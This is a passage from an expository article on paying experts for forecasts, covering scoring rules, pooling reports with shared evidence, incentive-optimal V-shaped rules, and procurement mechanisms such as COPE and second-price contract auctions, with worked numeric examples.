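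The principal can't work this out from the percentages, because an expert who had seen 79 wet days in 98 would also say 80%. Treating the reports as independent evidence about tomorrow also fails: multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 1 to 2 gives 67%. That method suited the earlier yes/no event, but here the samples are evidence about a rate, and they are independent only given that rate.

The principal could ask the experts directly how many days they have seen. Because tomorrow's weather is the only outcome the payment can depend on, every answer to that question must earn the same amount. Experts therefore lose nothing by either telling the truth or exaggerating, and anyone who wants to pull the final forecast their way will exaggerate.

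### Asking whether two days will be alike

Frongillo and colleagues solve this by waiting for two outcomes and also asking for the probability that the two days will be both wet or both dry. The principal pays for the chance of rain by the logarithmic rule and for this second answer by the quadratic score.

An expert who knew for certain that the chance of rain was 80% would answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert who is unsure of the chance gives a higher answer, because whatever the true chance is, both days share it. The increase is twice the variance of the expert's belief about the chance of rain, and it shrinks as the data accumulate. Let *a* be the expert's answer to the new question and *s* the answer that someone certain of the same percentage would give. Then

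*a* − *s* = (1 − *s*)/(*n* + 1), so *n* = (1 − *a*)/(*a* − *s*).

| | Saw 7 wet days in 8 | Saw 1 dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.800 | 0.333 |
| Answer if certain of that chance (*s*) | 0.680 | 0.556 |
| Chance that two days are alike (*a*) | 0.709 | 0.667 |
| *n* | 10 | 3 |
| Days seen (*n* − 2) | 8 | 1 |

Multiplying each expert's *n* by their chance of rain gives eight wet days for the first expert and one for the second. Subtracting the imaginary wet day from each count leaves seven real wet days for the first and none for the second. The principal can then compute the pooled forecast of 73%.

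This works in theory, but it needs very exact answers. If the better-informed expert rounds 0.709 to 0.70, the formula gives 13 days instead of eight, and the pooled forecast rises to 75%. If the expert who had seen 98 days rounds 0.683 to 0.68, the formula gives an infinite sample. The payment does little to discourage rounding, because answering 0.70 instead of 0.709 costs the expert less than a hundredth of a cent on the one-dollar scale. The method is therefore most useful for separating experts who have seen very little from those who have seen a fair amount, which is also where the weights matter most.

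It also requires two outcomes that share an underlying probability and are otherwise independent. Successive days of real weather don't quite meet this requirement, and an election doesn't meet it at all.

Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitability*, find similar limits in a different setting. A drug company knows more than the regulator about the fraction of patients a drug helps, and the regulator can base payments only on a few trials of its own. With a trial on one patient, the regulator can elicit only the mean of the company's belief about that fraction. With trials on two patients, it can also elicit the variance. No finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median or the mode. When the data are counts that follow the Poisson distribution, such as loan defaults in a year, a single observation can be enough to elicit the entire belief.

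### Evidence that experts share

Knowing the sample sizes is enough only if the experts saw different days. Otherwise, adding up their samples counts the shared days twice. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by asking experts to predict each other's reports.

In a small version of their example, the quantity is the sum of four independent numbers that each average zero. Three experts each see one private number, and all three see the fourth. If the private numbers are 1, −2 and 3 and the common number is 2, the experts report 3, 0 and 5. The correct total is 4, but the reports add up to 8 because they include the common number three times. The principal asks one expert to predict another's report. That expert knows the common number and expects the other's private number to be zero, so answers 2. The principal then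 subtracts the two extra copies of the common number from 8 and gets 4.

The principal can pay for this prediction with a quadratic score that compares it with the other expert's report. The other expert reports honestly because their payment depends on the outcome, so the expert making the prediction is honest too.

When any group of experts may share evidence, one question per expert is enough to pool all the experts' evidence. With half as many questions as experts, half of the avoidable error can remain in the worst case. The principal doesn't need to know which experts share evidence, but the experts must know how everyone's evidence is related, and some questions require long chains of reasoning about what others believe. Most human panels would probably struggle with anything beyond the simplest version.

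### Experts who can give only a range

So far each expert has had a single probability in mind, but some will say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies how to pay such an expert. It begins with an impossibility result that earlier work had found in other forms. If an honest range must do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the range, then the rule must pay the same amount whatever the expert reports.

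The graph of lines shows why. A reported range earns one payment if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected payment is also a straight line. For an expert who believes the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% to report that range honestly, its line must be at least as high as the curve everywhere in the range. But the line can't rise above the curve, or an expert with a precise belief there, such as 60%, would report the range instead. The curve must therefore be straight from 50% to 70%. Since an expert might also hold the range from 0% to 100%, the whole curve must be straight, which means the payment doesn't depend on what the expert reports.

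Singh and colleagues avoid this by having the principal say in advance how she will turn a range into a decision. After receiving the report, she picks a point in the range at random, say a quarter or two thirds of the way up, and acts on that probability. The expert knows only how likely each point is to be picked, and receives a share of her resulting gain. Because any point might be picked, moving either end of the range away from what the expert believes lowers the expected payment. If she always used the midpoint, an expert who believes 50% to 70% could report 60%, or 40% to 80%, and be paid the same.

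This argument assumes that experts judge their own prospects with the same weights that the principal draws. An expert who always judges by the worst case in their own range has no particular reason to use those weights, and may still do better by shading their report away from what they believe.

The principal should also find out what an expert means by a range. Someone who says "50% to 70%" may have a single forecast of 60% and be describing uncertainty about the long-run rate. In that case the principal can use ordinary scoring rules, and she will learn more from the question about two days than from the range.

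## Paying enough to make experts do the work

An expert will do research only if it raises their expected payment by at least the cost of the research. This increase, called the *incentive to work*, is the expected payment to an expert who gets the signal minus the expected payment to one who doesn't.

Raising all the payments by the same factor strengthens any incentive, so Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, compare rules on equal terms by requiring every payment to lie between 0 and 1. They look for the rule with the strongest incentive within those limits. They took up the problem after the usual scoring rules failed to get students to put effort into grading each other's work.

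One possible payment rule for the yes/no event is the quadratic score. Another is to pay an expert a dollar for correctly predicting whether the event will happen.

| | Quadratic score | Prize for naming the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without research | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Expected payment with research | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Incentive to work | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Scale that covers a $90 cost | $1,000 | $300 |
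| Expected payment at that scale | $840 | $240 |

At these scales, an expert who does the research expects to earn exactly $90 more than an idle one under either rule. This is just enough, assuming that an expert who breaks even on the research will do it. But an idle expert would expect to earn $750 under the quadratic score and only $150 under the prize. Under limited liability the principal can't take this money back, so the expected payment is the cost of the research plus whatever an idle expert would have earned.

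The principal can avoid part of the $750 by accepting only reports of 20%, 50% and 80%. The lowest possible payment is then $360, which she can deduct from every payment without making any of them negative. This brings the cost of the quadratic score down to $480, which is still twice as much as the prize.

### When experts can lose money

Suppose the expert can afford to pay $150 up front for the chance to win the $300 prize. An expert who does no research now earns nothing on average. One who does the research gains $150 with probability 80% and loses $150 with probability 20%, for an average gain of $90, which equals the cost of the research. The principal's expected payment, net of the upfront fee, falls from $240 to $90, the first-best price.

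The quadratic score can also reach $90, with an entry fee of $750, but an expert who reports 80% and is wrong then loses $390 instead of $150. The choice between the two rules doesn't affect the principal's costs if experts can bear any loss, but it matters more when they can afford to lose less.

Smaller deposits also help, because each dollar the expert deposits lowers the expected payment by a dollar. The deposit needed to reach the first best is proportional to the cost of the research, so $9 of research would need a deposit of only $15. Whitmeyer and Zhang similarly find that a principal doesn't need large penalties if information is cheap enough or if she doesn't ask the expert to learn too much.

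The more a motivated expert costs, the fewer the principal hires. The principal who hired three experts at $90 each hires only one at $240, because the second would save her just $127. Her expected squared error then rises from 0.085 to 0.16. If she uses the quadratic score without a deposit, she hires nobody, even at the reduced price of $480. Under the prize rule, the second expert becomes worth hiring once each expert can deposit about $113, and the third once each can deposit about $141.

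### Why the best rule is V-shaped

The height of a proper rule's convex curve at a given belief is the payment an honest expert with that belief expects. The incentive to work is therefore the curve's average height at the posteriors the expert might reach, minus its height at the prior.

We can replace any such curve with two straight lines running from its height at the prior to its heights at the two edges. A convex curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so the replacement is at least as high at every posterior and exactly as high at the prior. The incentive therefore can't fall. The new lines are also no steeper than lines the original rule used, so the payments stay within their limits. This means no rule can beat the best V-shaped rule with its point at the prior.

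The limits on payments determine how sharp the V can be. Let the prior be *μ*, and let the slopes of the two arms differ by *k*. If we extend both lines across the graph, they are *kμ* apart at the left edge and *k*(1 − *μ*) apart at the right. Neither gap can exceed 1, so the largest possible *k* is one divided by the larger of *μ* and 1 − *μ*. With *b* for the posterior, the incentive is then

E[max(*b* − *μ*, 0)] / max(*μ*, 1 − *μ*).

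In the yes/no example, the posterior is 0.3 above the prior half the time, so the incentive is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30. This follows from the theorem of Li and colleagues, which implies that the prize for naming the right side is the best rule with payments between 0 and 1.

When the prior isn't 50%, the principal should ask whether the probability is above or below the prior, and pay more for the less likely outcome. Liu and Saona (2026) give the payments in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. For an event with a prior of 10%, an expert who says "above" gets $1 if the event happens, and one who says "below" gets 11 cents if it doesn't. Either answer pays an expert who has done no research 10 cents on average.

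Suppose research on this event moves the expert's forecast to 30% one time in five and to 5% otherwise. The V gives an incentive of 0.044 and the quadratic score gives 0.010. Paying a dollar for naming the more likely outcome gives no incentive, because the expert would say "no" whatever the research showed.

The quadratic score does worst, relative to the V, when signals are weak. Li and colleagues show that if the best rule gives an incentive of *c*, the quadratic score gives at least *c*² and sometimes no more. In the yes/no example it gives exactly this minimum, 0.30² = 0.09. If research moved the expert only from 50% to 55% or 45%, the V would give 0.05 and the quadratic score 0.0025, a twentieth as much. But the principal can use the quadratic score without knowing the prior, and no other single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32 times as much.

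Under a V, an expert may not do the research if the principal gets the prior wrong. If the principal offers $300 for naming the right side, but the expert already thinks the event has a 60% chance, research raises the expert's chance of winning only from 60% to 80%. That is worth $60, which is too little to make the expert do it. The principal would need to offer a prize of $450. Under the quadratic score on its $1,000 scale, research would still be worth $84 to the expert. Li and colleagues prove that an error of *ε* in the prior reduces the V's incentive by at most 3*ε*, but if the prize was set to cover the cost exactly, even a small reduction leaves it too low.

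### The least she can pay

Li and colleagues cap the payments and maximise the incentive. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, fix the cost of the research and minimise the expected payment, with limited liability but no upper cap. Under their rule, the expert names an outcome and is paid only if it occurs. The prize is inversely proportional to the outcome's prior probability, so a guess made without research has the same expected value, *α*, whichever outcome the expert names.

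No rule can do better, and the case of two outcomes shows why. Each report has a line on the graph of expected payments. To keep an idle expert's expected payment to at most *α*, every line must be at or below *α* at the prior, and limited liability keeps every line at or above zero at both edges. One prize gives the line that starts at zero on the left and passes through *α* at the prior, which is as high as these limits allow everywhere to the right of the prior. The other prize does the same to the left of the prior, with a line that is zero at the right edge.

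Let *M* be the average, over the signals the expert might receive, of the largest ratio of posterior to prior probability for any outcome. The expert's expected payment is *αM* with research and *α* without it, so

*α* = cost / (*M* − 1), and the expected payment is cost + *α*.

In the yes/no example, *M* is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so *α* is $150 and each prize is $300. The expected payment is the same $240. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, the same $90 of research would cost the principal $540 on average. Even a signal that was always right would cost $180, because an expert who tossed a coin instead of doing the research would still win half the time.

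Questions that are harder to guess are therefore cheaper to ask. If there are ten equally likely outcomes and $90 of research reveals the right one, the expected payment is $100. But when some outcomes are more likely than others, the prizes can become awkwardly large. For the event with a 10% prior, the principal would have to offer $2,025 for a correct "yes" and $225 for a correct "no", although she would pay only $292.50 on average.

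If there are several outcomes and payments are capped, the best rule works like a betting account. Liu and Saona take this rule from later work by Li and colleagues. The principal gives the expert a budget to spend on tickets. Each ticket pays up to $1 if a particular outcome occurs, and its price is that outcome's prior probability. The expert buys tickets first on the outcomes whose probability has risen most relative to the prior, until the budget runs out. The principal still has to work out which budget gives the strongest incentive.

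### What a V does not tell her

The drawback of a V-shaped rule is that it pays for the direction of a report but not for its confidence. In an example from Liu and Saona, an expert who believes an event is 75% likely earns the same by reporting 60%, 75% or 90%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

The principal loses no information from this if she knows that every signal is right 80% of the time, because "above" then always means 80%. But if some signals are stronger than others, she can't tell how much weight to give each report when she combines them.

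Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty the unique best choice. For the yes/no event, the principal can calculate what this costs. Each row of the table scales the payments to just cover $90 of research.

| Share of quadratic score in the mixture | Incentive on the 0–1 scale | Expected payment | Loss from reporting 70% when believing 80% |
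|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | $240 | $0 |
| 10% | 0.279 | $259 | $0.32 |
| 50% | 0.195 | $378 | $2.31 |
| 100% | 0.090 | $840 | $10 |

A 10% share adds only $19 to the expected payment. In theory this is enough, but 32 cents won't do much to discourage an expert who prefers round numbers, let alone one who wants to influence the forecast. A principal who needs accurate confidence levels has to pay for them, and the amount depends on how her aggregation rule uses them.

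### Other aims lead to other rules

So far the expert has had one piece of research to do, and the principal has known what it could show. Liu and Saona survey the work that relaxes these assumptions, and find that the best rule depends on both the principal's aim and the limits on what she can pay. (They also find that a version of the V remains best for risk-averse experts facing a yes/no question.)

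| Aim | Limit on payments | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest incentive to obtain one signal | Every payment between 0 and 1 | V with its point at the prior |
| Smallest expected payment for one signal | No payment below 0 | Prize for naming the outcome, larger for unlikely ones |
| Smallest error when the expert buys samples one at a time | Fixed average payment to a perfectly informed expert | Depends on how much large errors matter |
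| Largest worst-case incentive when the signal is unknown | Honest expert's expected payment between 0 and 1 | Several straight pieces, or the quadratic or logarithmic rule for many small signals |
| Highest precision for an unknown quantity | Every payment between 0 and a fixed budget | Fixed prize for being close enough |

### Experts who buy evidence a piece at a time

Many experts can keep gathering evidence until more isn't worth the effort. Neyman, with Georgy Noarov and Matthew Weinberg, models this using a coin whose chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The expert can flip the coin as many times as they like today, at a cost of *c* per flip, and then forecasts a single flip tomorrow. Running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions is much like this, because each run works like one flip and takes about the same amount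 of computing.

A V works badly here. After seven heads in eight flips, the expert's estimate is 80%, and one more flip can't bring it below 50%. If the V has its point at 50%, that flip alone doesn't raise the expert's expected payment.

What matters for the next flip is how sharply the curve bends at the expert's current belief. With *G*″ for this curvature, after *n* flips of a coin whose chance of heads is *p*, another flip raises the expected payment by about *p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*)/(2*n*²). The expert stops when this falls below *c*, so the number of flips is roughly

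*n* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*) / 2*c*).

To compare rules, Neyman scales each one so that an expert who never flips the coin earns 0, and an expert who knows the coin's true chance of heads earns 1 on average. If this unit is worth $1,000 and a flip costs 10 cents, an expert paid by the quadratic score makes about 173 flips when the true chance is 50%, but only 104 when it is 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expert makes about 161 flips in both cases, because the rule's curvature is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which cancels the other factor, *p*(1 − *p*).

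The expert's squared error is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Substituting the number of flips and averaging over all possible coins gives a single figure for each rule, which Neyman calls its *incentivization index*. For errors raised to the power *ℓ*, the index is

∫ (*p*(1 − *p*) / *G*″(*p*))^(*ℓ*/4) d*p*, taken from 0 to 1.

When flips are cheap enough, the rule with the lower index gives the smaller expected error. Neyman's simulations suggest that the ranking also holds at realistic costs.

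For squared error, the quadratic score's index is about 9% higher than the logarithmic rule's. A less familiar rule does about 1% better than the logarithmic one. It pays −√((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the probability the expert gave to what happened, and Neyman finds it close to the best possible. If the principal cares more about avoiding large errors, she should choose a rule that is gentler at the extremes. The logarithmic rule is nearly optimal for the fourth power of the error, and the quadratic score is nearly optimal for the sixteenth.

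In these formulas, the expected squared error is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the cost of a flip to the scale of the payments, so the principal has to quadruple the payments to halve it. Both the logarithmic rule and the rule that slightly beats it have unlimited penalties, so neither satisfies limited liability.

### When the principal doesn't know what the expert can learn

A principal who knows the prior but not the accuracy of the signal can still use a V, since its shape depends only on the prior. She has to make the prize large enough to motivate the least accurate expert she wants to work. The problem is harder if she doesn't know the expert's prior. Suppose it could be either 30% or 70%, and research is equally likely to move the expert's belief up or down by ten points. With a V centred on 50%, the expert has no reason to work in either case, because research never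 moves the belief across 50%.

A rule with a kink at each possible starting point solves this. The expert can take a safe 70 cents, or bet on either outcome and win $1 if it occurs. At a belief of 30%, the safe payment and a bet on "no" are both worth 70 cents. If research lowers the belief to 20%, the bet is worth 80 cents, so the incentive to work is 0.05. The incentive is also 0.05 for an expert who starts at 70%, by symmetry. The quadratic score gives both experts an incentive of 0.01.

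Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study a general version of this problem. The principal has a list of signals the expert might have, and chooses the rule that maximizes the smallest incentive over the list. When the list is finite, the best curve consists of straight pieces, and they give an efficient way to calculate it.

Their results also show when the familiar rules are best. A signal that moves a belief only slightly gives an incentive of about half the curvature times the variance of the movement. If small signals of the same size can arrive at any belief, the incentive is weakest where the curve bends least. Among curves that fit between heights of 0 and 1, the parabola has the greatest curvature at the point where it bends least, so the quadratic score is best. With coin flips, beliefs near 0% or 100% move less, so the curve has to bend more sharply there, as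 it does under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule is eligible because Chen and Yu limit only what an honest expert expects to earn, and allow individual payments to be much larger or smaller.

### A prize for being close

An expert forecasting a quantity such as next year's sales usually decides how precise to make the estimate. Wu considers a principal who wants the most precise estimate a fixed budget can buy and has no use for leftover money, as with a grant whose unspent funds she would have to return. If errors are normally distributed, the best rule is to pay the expert the entire budget if the estimate is within a certain distance of the truth and nothing otherwise.

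The argument resembles the one for the V. Any rule that pays less as the error grows can be replaced with an all-or-nothing prize that has the same expected value at the expert's current precision. This moves money from large errors to small ones. Higher precision makes small errors more likely relative to large ones, so the expert gains more from extra precision under the prize than under the original rule.

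An expert has less reason to work carefully if the window is so narrow that careful forecasts usually miss it, or so wide that careless ones usually hit it. Reducing the standard deviation of the error by 1% raises the chance of winning by about 0.35 percentage points if the window extends half a standard deviation on each side of the truth, 0.48 points if it extends one, and 0.22 points if it extends two. The best window extends one standard deviation of the expert's final error on each side, so the expert wins about 68% of the time. If that chance is too low to get the expert to take part, the principal has to widen the window until it is high enough.

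A principal who keeps unspent money should choose a narrower window. With a window of half a standard deviation, she pays the prize 56% as often as with a window of one standard deviation, but the incentive is 73% as strong. Wu shows that when errors are normal, this kind of prize is still the cheapest way to obtain a given precision.

The expert does best by reporting an honest estimate, but the prize gives no way to tell how precise that estimate is. Wu notes that also asking for the precision would not help, because an expert whose stated precision affects the payment will state whichever figure pays most.

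### Several questions at once

Research often bears on several questions, and the principal can score the forecasts separately and average the scores. Li and colleagues show that this can waste most of the incentive. Suppose there are ten yes/no questions, each with a prior of 50%, and a single $90 investigation covers all of them. For each question, the investigation has an independent 10% chance of revealing the answer and otherwise reveals nothing.

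If the principal averages ten separate prizes, the investigation raises the expected score by only 0.05. The total prize must then be $1,800 to cover the cost of investigating, and she pays $990 on average. Spot checks that score one question picked at random give the same weak incentive.

An expert who can choose which question to be scored on after doing the research has a much larger incentive to do it. The research has a 65% chance of settling at least one question, and the expert then picks a settled one. Doing the research therefore raises the chance of winning by about 33 percentage points. The principal needs a prize of only $276 and pays $228 on average.

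When beliefs are distributed symmetrically around the priors, letting the expert choose in this way is the best possible rule. In general, the best rule of this type provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, even if the questions are related. The principal needs to know only the priors. Averaging can be worse than the best rule by a factor proportional to the number of questions. In peer grading, scoring each student on one chosen criterion rewards students for spotting uncommon mistakes. For example, if 80% of submissions meet a criterion, a grader who is certain that one fails it gains four times as much as a grader who is certain that it passes.

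But the principal gets a reliable answer to only one question. If she asks for all ten and scores only the most promising one, the expert has little reason to answer the rest carefully.

The rule also assumes that one piece of work informs every answer. Suppose instead that each question needs its own $9 of research, and the expert decides in advance how many to investigate. With the $276 prize, the first question adds about $13.80 to the expected payment. Each further question adds 10% less than the one before, because the expert may already have an answer to bet on. The sixth would add only about $8.20, so the expert investigates only five.

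In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) look for rules that keep the expert working in this situation. They start with a single-question rule that pays half the prize for "don't know", all of it for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If research costs *c* and reveals the answer with probability *p*, the prize must be at least 2*c*/*p*, or $180 here, to motivate the expert to do it. Ten such prizes again come to $1,800.

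Two simple rules make better use of a limited budget. The first adds up the separate scores and limits the total to the permitted range. This works well when the expert is likely to answer many of the questions, because the total is then fairly predictable and seldom reaches either end of the range. The second pays the full prize if the reports pass a threshold, such as a certain number of correct answers, and nothing otherwise. It works well when research often finds nothing.

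The better of the two rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best rule could, however many questions there are. The principal also has to choose which questions to include. For the first rule, she can rank them by value per dollar of research. For the second, she should rank them by value divided by the probability that research reveals the answer. This favours questions that research is less likely to answer, because those it usually answers use up more of the limited prize.

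## Hiring experts whose costs are private

So far the principal has known what the research costs. If only the expert knows, asking the expert doesn't help much. If the principal reimburses whatever cost the expert reports, an expert whose research costs $60 will report $90, and the principal can't detect the lie from the finished forecast.

The principal can instead name a price that the expert accepts or declines. Suppose there is one expert for the yes/no event, whose cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. The expert can afford a deposit large enough that motivating the work adds nothing to the price. The signal saves the principal $270. If she offers $200, the expert always accepts and she gains $70. If she offers $135, the expert accepts only 67.5% of the time, but she gains $135 each time, or about $91 on average. No other price gives her a higher average gain, even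 though at $135 she loses some experts whose research would cost less than it is worth.

To see where the $135 comes from, let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the expert's cost is at most *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the density, the probability per dollar that the cost is right at *p*. Raising the price by a dollar brings in, with probability *f*, an expert who would have refused, and the principal gains *v* − *p* from that expert's signal, where *v* is what the signal is worth to her. It also costs her an extra dollar whenever the expert would have accepted anyway, which has probability *F*. She should stop raising the price when the two effects balance:

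*f* × (*v* − *p*) = *F*, or *v* = *p* + *F*/*f*.

She therefore treats an expert with cost *p* as if the cost were *p* + *F*/*f*. Economists call this the virtual cost, and we will call it the *adjusted cost*. When costs are spread evenly upward from zero, *F*/*f* equals *p*, so the adjusted cost is double the true one, which is why she stops at half of $270.

### How COPE sets effort and pay

COPE, which stands for "cost and prediction elicitation", applies this adjustment to experts who choose how precise to be. Luo and colleagues designed it for an unknown quantity with normally distributed errors. It works as follows:

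1. Each expert bids a cost type *θ*.
2. The principal adds *F*/*f* to each bid and finds the efforts that minimize expected loss plus adjusted costs.
3. She tells each expert how much effort to make, and offers a fee minus a multiple of the expert's squared error.
4. The experts do the work and report their estimates.
5. She combines the estimates, giving more weight to experts from whom she asked for more effort. (She also has to remove the prior, which every estimate already contains.)
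6. When the outcome appears, she pays.

The multiple makes the expert do the work and report honestly. The fee must make taking part worthwhile and bidding a false type unprofitable.

Take the case where each unit of precision costs the expert a constant *θ*, and write *q*(*θ*) for the effort the principal asks of that type. An expert who claims a slightly higher type, *θ* + *δ*, could do that type's work for *δ* × *q* less than it would cost someone who really had that type. To make honesty pay just as well, the principal has to let the cheaper expert keep that much more. Adding up these steps, from the expert's true type to the highest type she would still have hired, gives the information rent:

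rent = ∫ *q*(*z*) d*z*, taken from *θ* to the highest type she would hire.

When the principal asks type *θ* for one more unit of effort, she pays *θ* for the unit if she meets that type, and more rent if she meets a cheaper one. She meets type *θ* with density *f* and a cheaper type with probability *F*, so the cost per unit is *θ* + *F*/*f*, as it was for the single price. She asks for less effort than in the first best because doing so also reduces the rent she pays.

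### One expert wins the job

Let the prior variance be 1, and suppose the types are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Three experts bid 0.08, 0.18 and 0.5. The adjusted costs are 0.16, 0.36 and 1. With constant costs, the principal buys everything from the cheapest expert, and the earlier formula for the amount now uses the adjusted cost:

*q* = 1/√0.16 − 1 = 1.5.

The winner's estimate has a precision of 2.5, so the expected loss is 0.40. At the first best, the same expert would supply 2.54 units and the loss would be 0.28.

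The work costs the winner 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12. The principal would have hired the winner at any bid up to 0.18, so the winner's rent is the area under 1/√(2*z*) − 1 between 0.08 and 0.18, which is 0.10. The principal must therefore pay 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 on average.

The multiple has to make the expert stop at exactly 1.5 units. One more unit of precision lowers the expected squared error by about 1/(1 + *q*)² = 0.16, and it costs the expert 0.08, so the multiple is one half. The fee then has to be 0.42 for the average to come out right:

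payment = 0.42 − 0.5 × squared error.

(The preprint by Luo and colleagues prints a closed form for constant costs that disagrees with its own general payment formula. The figures here follow the general formula.)

The principal's loss plus payment comes to 0.62, compared with a first best of 0.49.

With types spread evenly from zero, the multiple is one half whatever the winner bids, because the adjusted cost is always twice the true cost. The terms containing the winner's bid also cancel out of the fee. If the runner-up bids *r*, and *r* is at most 0.5, the fee is

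√(2*r*) − *r*,

which is 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42 here. The expert with a type of 0.08 could have bid 0.12 or 0.17 and received the same contract. A bid above 0.18 would have lost the job and the profit of 0.10 with it. If the expert with a type of 0.18 had won by bidding below 0.08, the fee would have been set by the other expert's bid, at 0.32, and the winner would have expected to lose 0.10.

The contract also deters experts from taking the job and doing no work. An expert who just reports the prior mean has an average squared error of 1, and so expects to lose 0.08 (0.42 − 0.50).

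McCarthy's weatherman bought the whole business and so bore all of the client's loss, whereas COPE's winner bears half of it. Bearing only half weakens the winner's incentive to be accurate, which is why the loss rises from 0.28 to 0.40, but it also reduces the advantage that a cheap expert has over an expensive one, and therefore reduces the rent.

Competition also reduces the rent. Without the other two experts, the principal would still have refused any bid above 0.5, the bid at which the first unit's adjusted cost equals its value. The winner's fee would have been 0.50 and the rent 0.18.

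An expert under this contract has to pay the principal when the squared error exceeds 0.84, which is an error of more than about 0.92 in either direction. The winner's errors have a standard deviation of 0.63, so this happens about 15% of the time even though the winner has done everything the principal asked.

### Several experts share the job

Now take the rising cost from before, ½*θq*². Someone with a slightly lower type saves ½*q*² per unit of *θ*, and the same reasoning gives an adjusted cost of ½(*θ* + *F*/*f*)*q*². The types are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three experts bid 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The principal doubles each bid and sets the efforts so that the next unit has the same adjusted cost from everyone:

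2*θᵢqᵢ* = 1/(1 + *Q*)².

This gives a total effort *Q* of about 0.93.

| Cost type | Effort under COPE | Effort at the first best | Multiple of squared error | Chance of owing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 30% |

The work costs 0.062, the rents add 0.044, and the expected loss is 0.517, for a total of 0.62. The first best is 0.56, and the gap between the two is about half as large as in the constant-cost example. An expert who bids high here gets less work rather than losing the whole job, but the rent lost on that work is more than the gain from the higher price.

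These contracts can look odd. The last expert's work costs 0.009, and the average payment just covers that cost, but the fee is about 0.16 and the expert ends up owing money nearly a third of the time. Many people would turn down that bet for so small a job.

Luo and colleagues simulated COPE with 3 to 19 experts over 50,000 trials and found that it came within 10% of the first best, or within 3% with rising costs. Those gaps leave out the rent, so the principal's own shortfall can be much larger. In the constant-cost example above, everyone's combined gain is 7% below the first best, while the principal's gain is 26% below it.

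They also compared COPE with schemes that treat all experts as equally capable. The preprint's abstract put the improvement in the principal's profit at more than 30%, but the published abstract of Luo and colleagues gives a range of 5% to 30%, which is the one to use.

### Auctioning the job

To adjust the bids, the principal needs to know how costs are distributed. She can do without this by auctioning the contract.

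*Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) uses an auction to set the price in McCarthy's sale. The winner receives everything the forecast saves the principal, minus the price. Each expert bids the most they would pay for this contract, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The contract is the scoring rule generated by the principal's own convex curve, so the winner reports honestly and does exactly the research the principal would have chosen if she bore the cost herself.

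In the yes/no example, the forecast saves the principal $750 − $3,000 × (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is the outcome and *p* the report. This averages $270 for an expert whose signal is right 80% of the time. An expert with research costs of $90 therefore bids $180, and one with costs of $120 bids $150. The first expert wins and pays $150. The principal pays the winner $270 on average, so her average net payment is $120, the runner-up's cost. Her total cost is $600, the same as if the second expert were on her own staff and she paid only the cost of the research. Braverman and Oshri prove that this equality holds in general.

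Experts need not describe their methods or their costs in this auction. An expert with a better signal can bid more for the same contract, so a single bid reflects both skill and cost. But the winner takes a large risk, gaining $480 if the signal is right and losing $1,320 if it is wrong. If the principal already knows that both experts' signals are right 80% of the time, she can get the same work by charging the winner $200 for a contract that pays $400 if the signal is right. The average payment is still $120, but the winner can lose at most $200, plus the cost of the research.

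*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) describes an auction for data instead of forecasts. When the buyer knows how informative each seller's data are, she divides each seller's price by the information in one observation. The seller with the lowest price per unit of information wins and gets the runner-up's price per unit. The buyer then buys as much as she wants at that price. Her total is again what it would have been if she had bought from the runner-up at cost.

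The table applies each scheme to the constant-cost example, in which the two lowest types are 0.08 and 0.18.

| Scheme | Effort | Loss | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 2.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| COPE | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Braverman and Oshri | 2.54 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.36 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

COPE does better here because the two lowest bids are far apart. If the best expert's type had been 0.17, competition alone would have kept the rent low, and cutting the effort would have been mostly wasteful. COPE's total would then have been 0.71, compared with an unchanged 0.67 for the auctions.

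Knowing the distribution of costs lowers the total on average. With three experts whose types are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average total is 0.66 at the first best, 0.80 under COPE and 0.87 under either auction. With five experts, the average under either auction falls to 0.77. So a principal who can find two more bidders gains more from adding them than from learning the distribution, which fits Osband's finding on the value of competition.

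### Asking for a fixed precision

Some principals need an estimate of a certain precision and gain nothing from more. For this case, Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, propose hiring the expert who reports the lowest cost of reaching that precision. The expert reports an estimate and its precision, and the principal pays by a strictly proper scoring rule. She uses the runner-up's costs to scale the rule so that the runner-up, if hired, would have chosen exactly the required precision and broken even.

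The winner's costs are lower, so the winner keeps going. How far depends on the rule. Suppose the principal requires a precision of 1, and a unit of precision costs the winner 1 and the runner-up 2. (The quadratic rule here is a version that scores a whole bell curve, not the squared error of a single estimate.)

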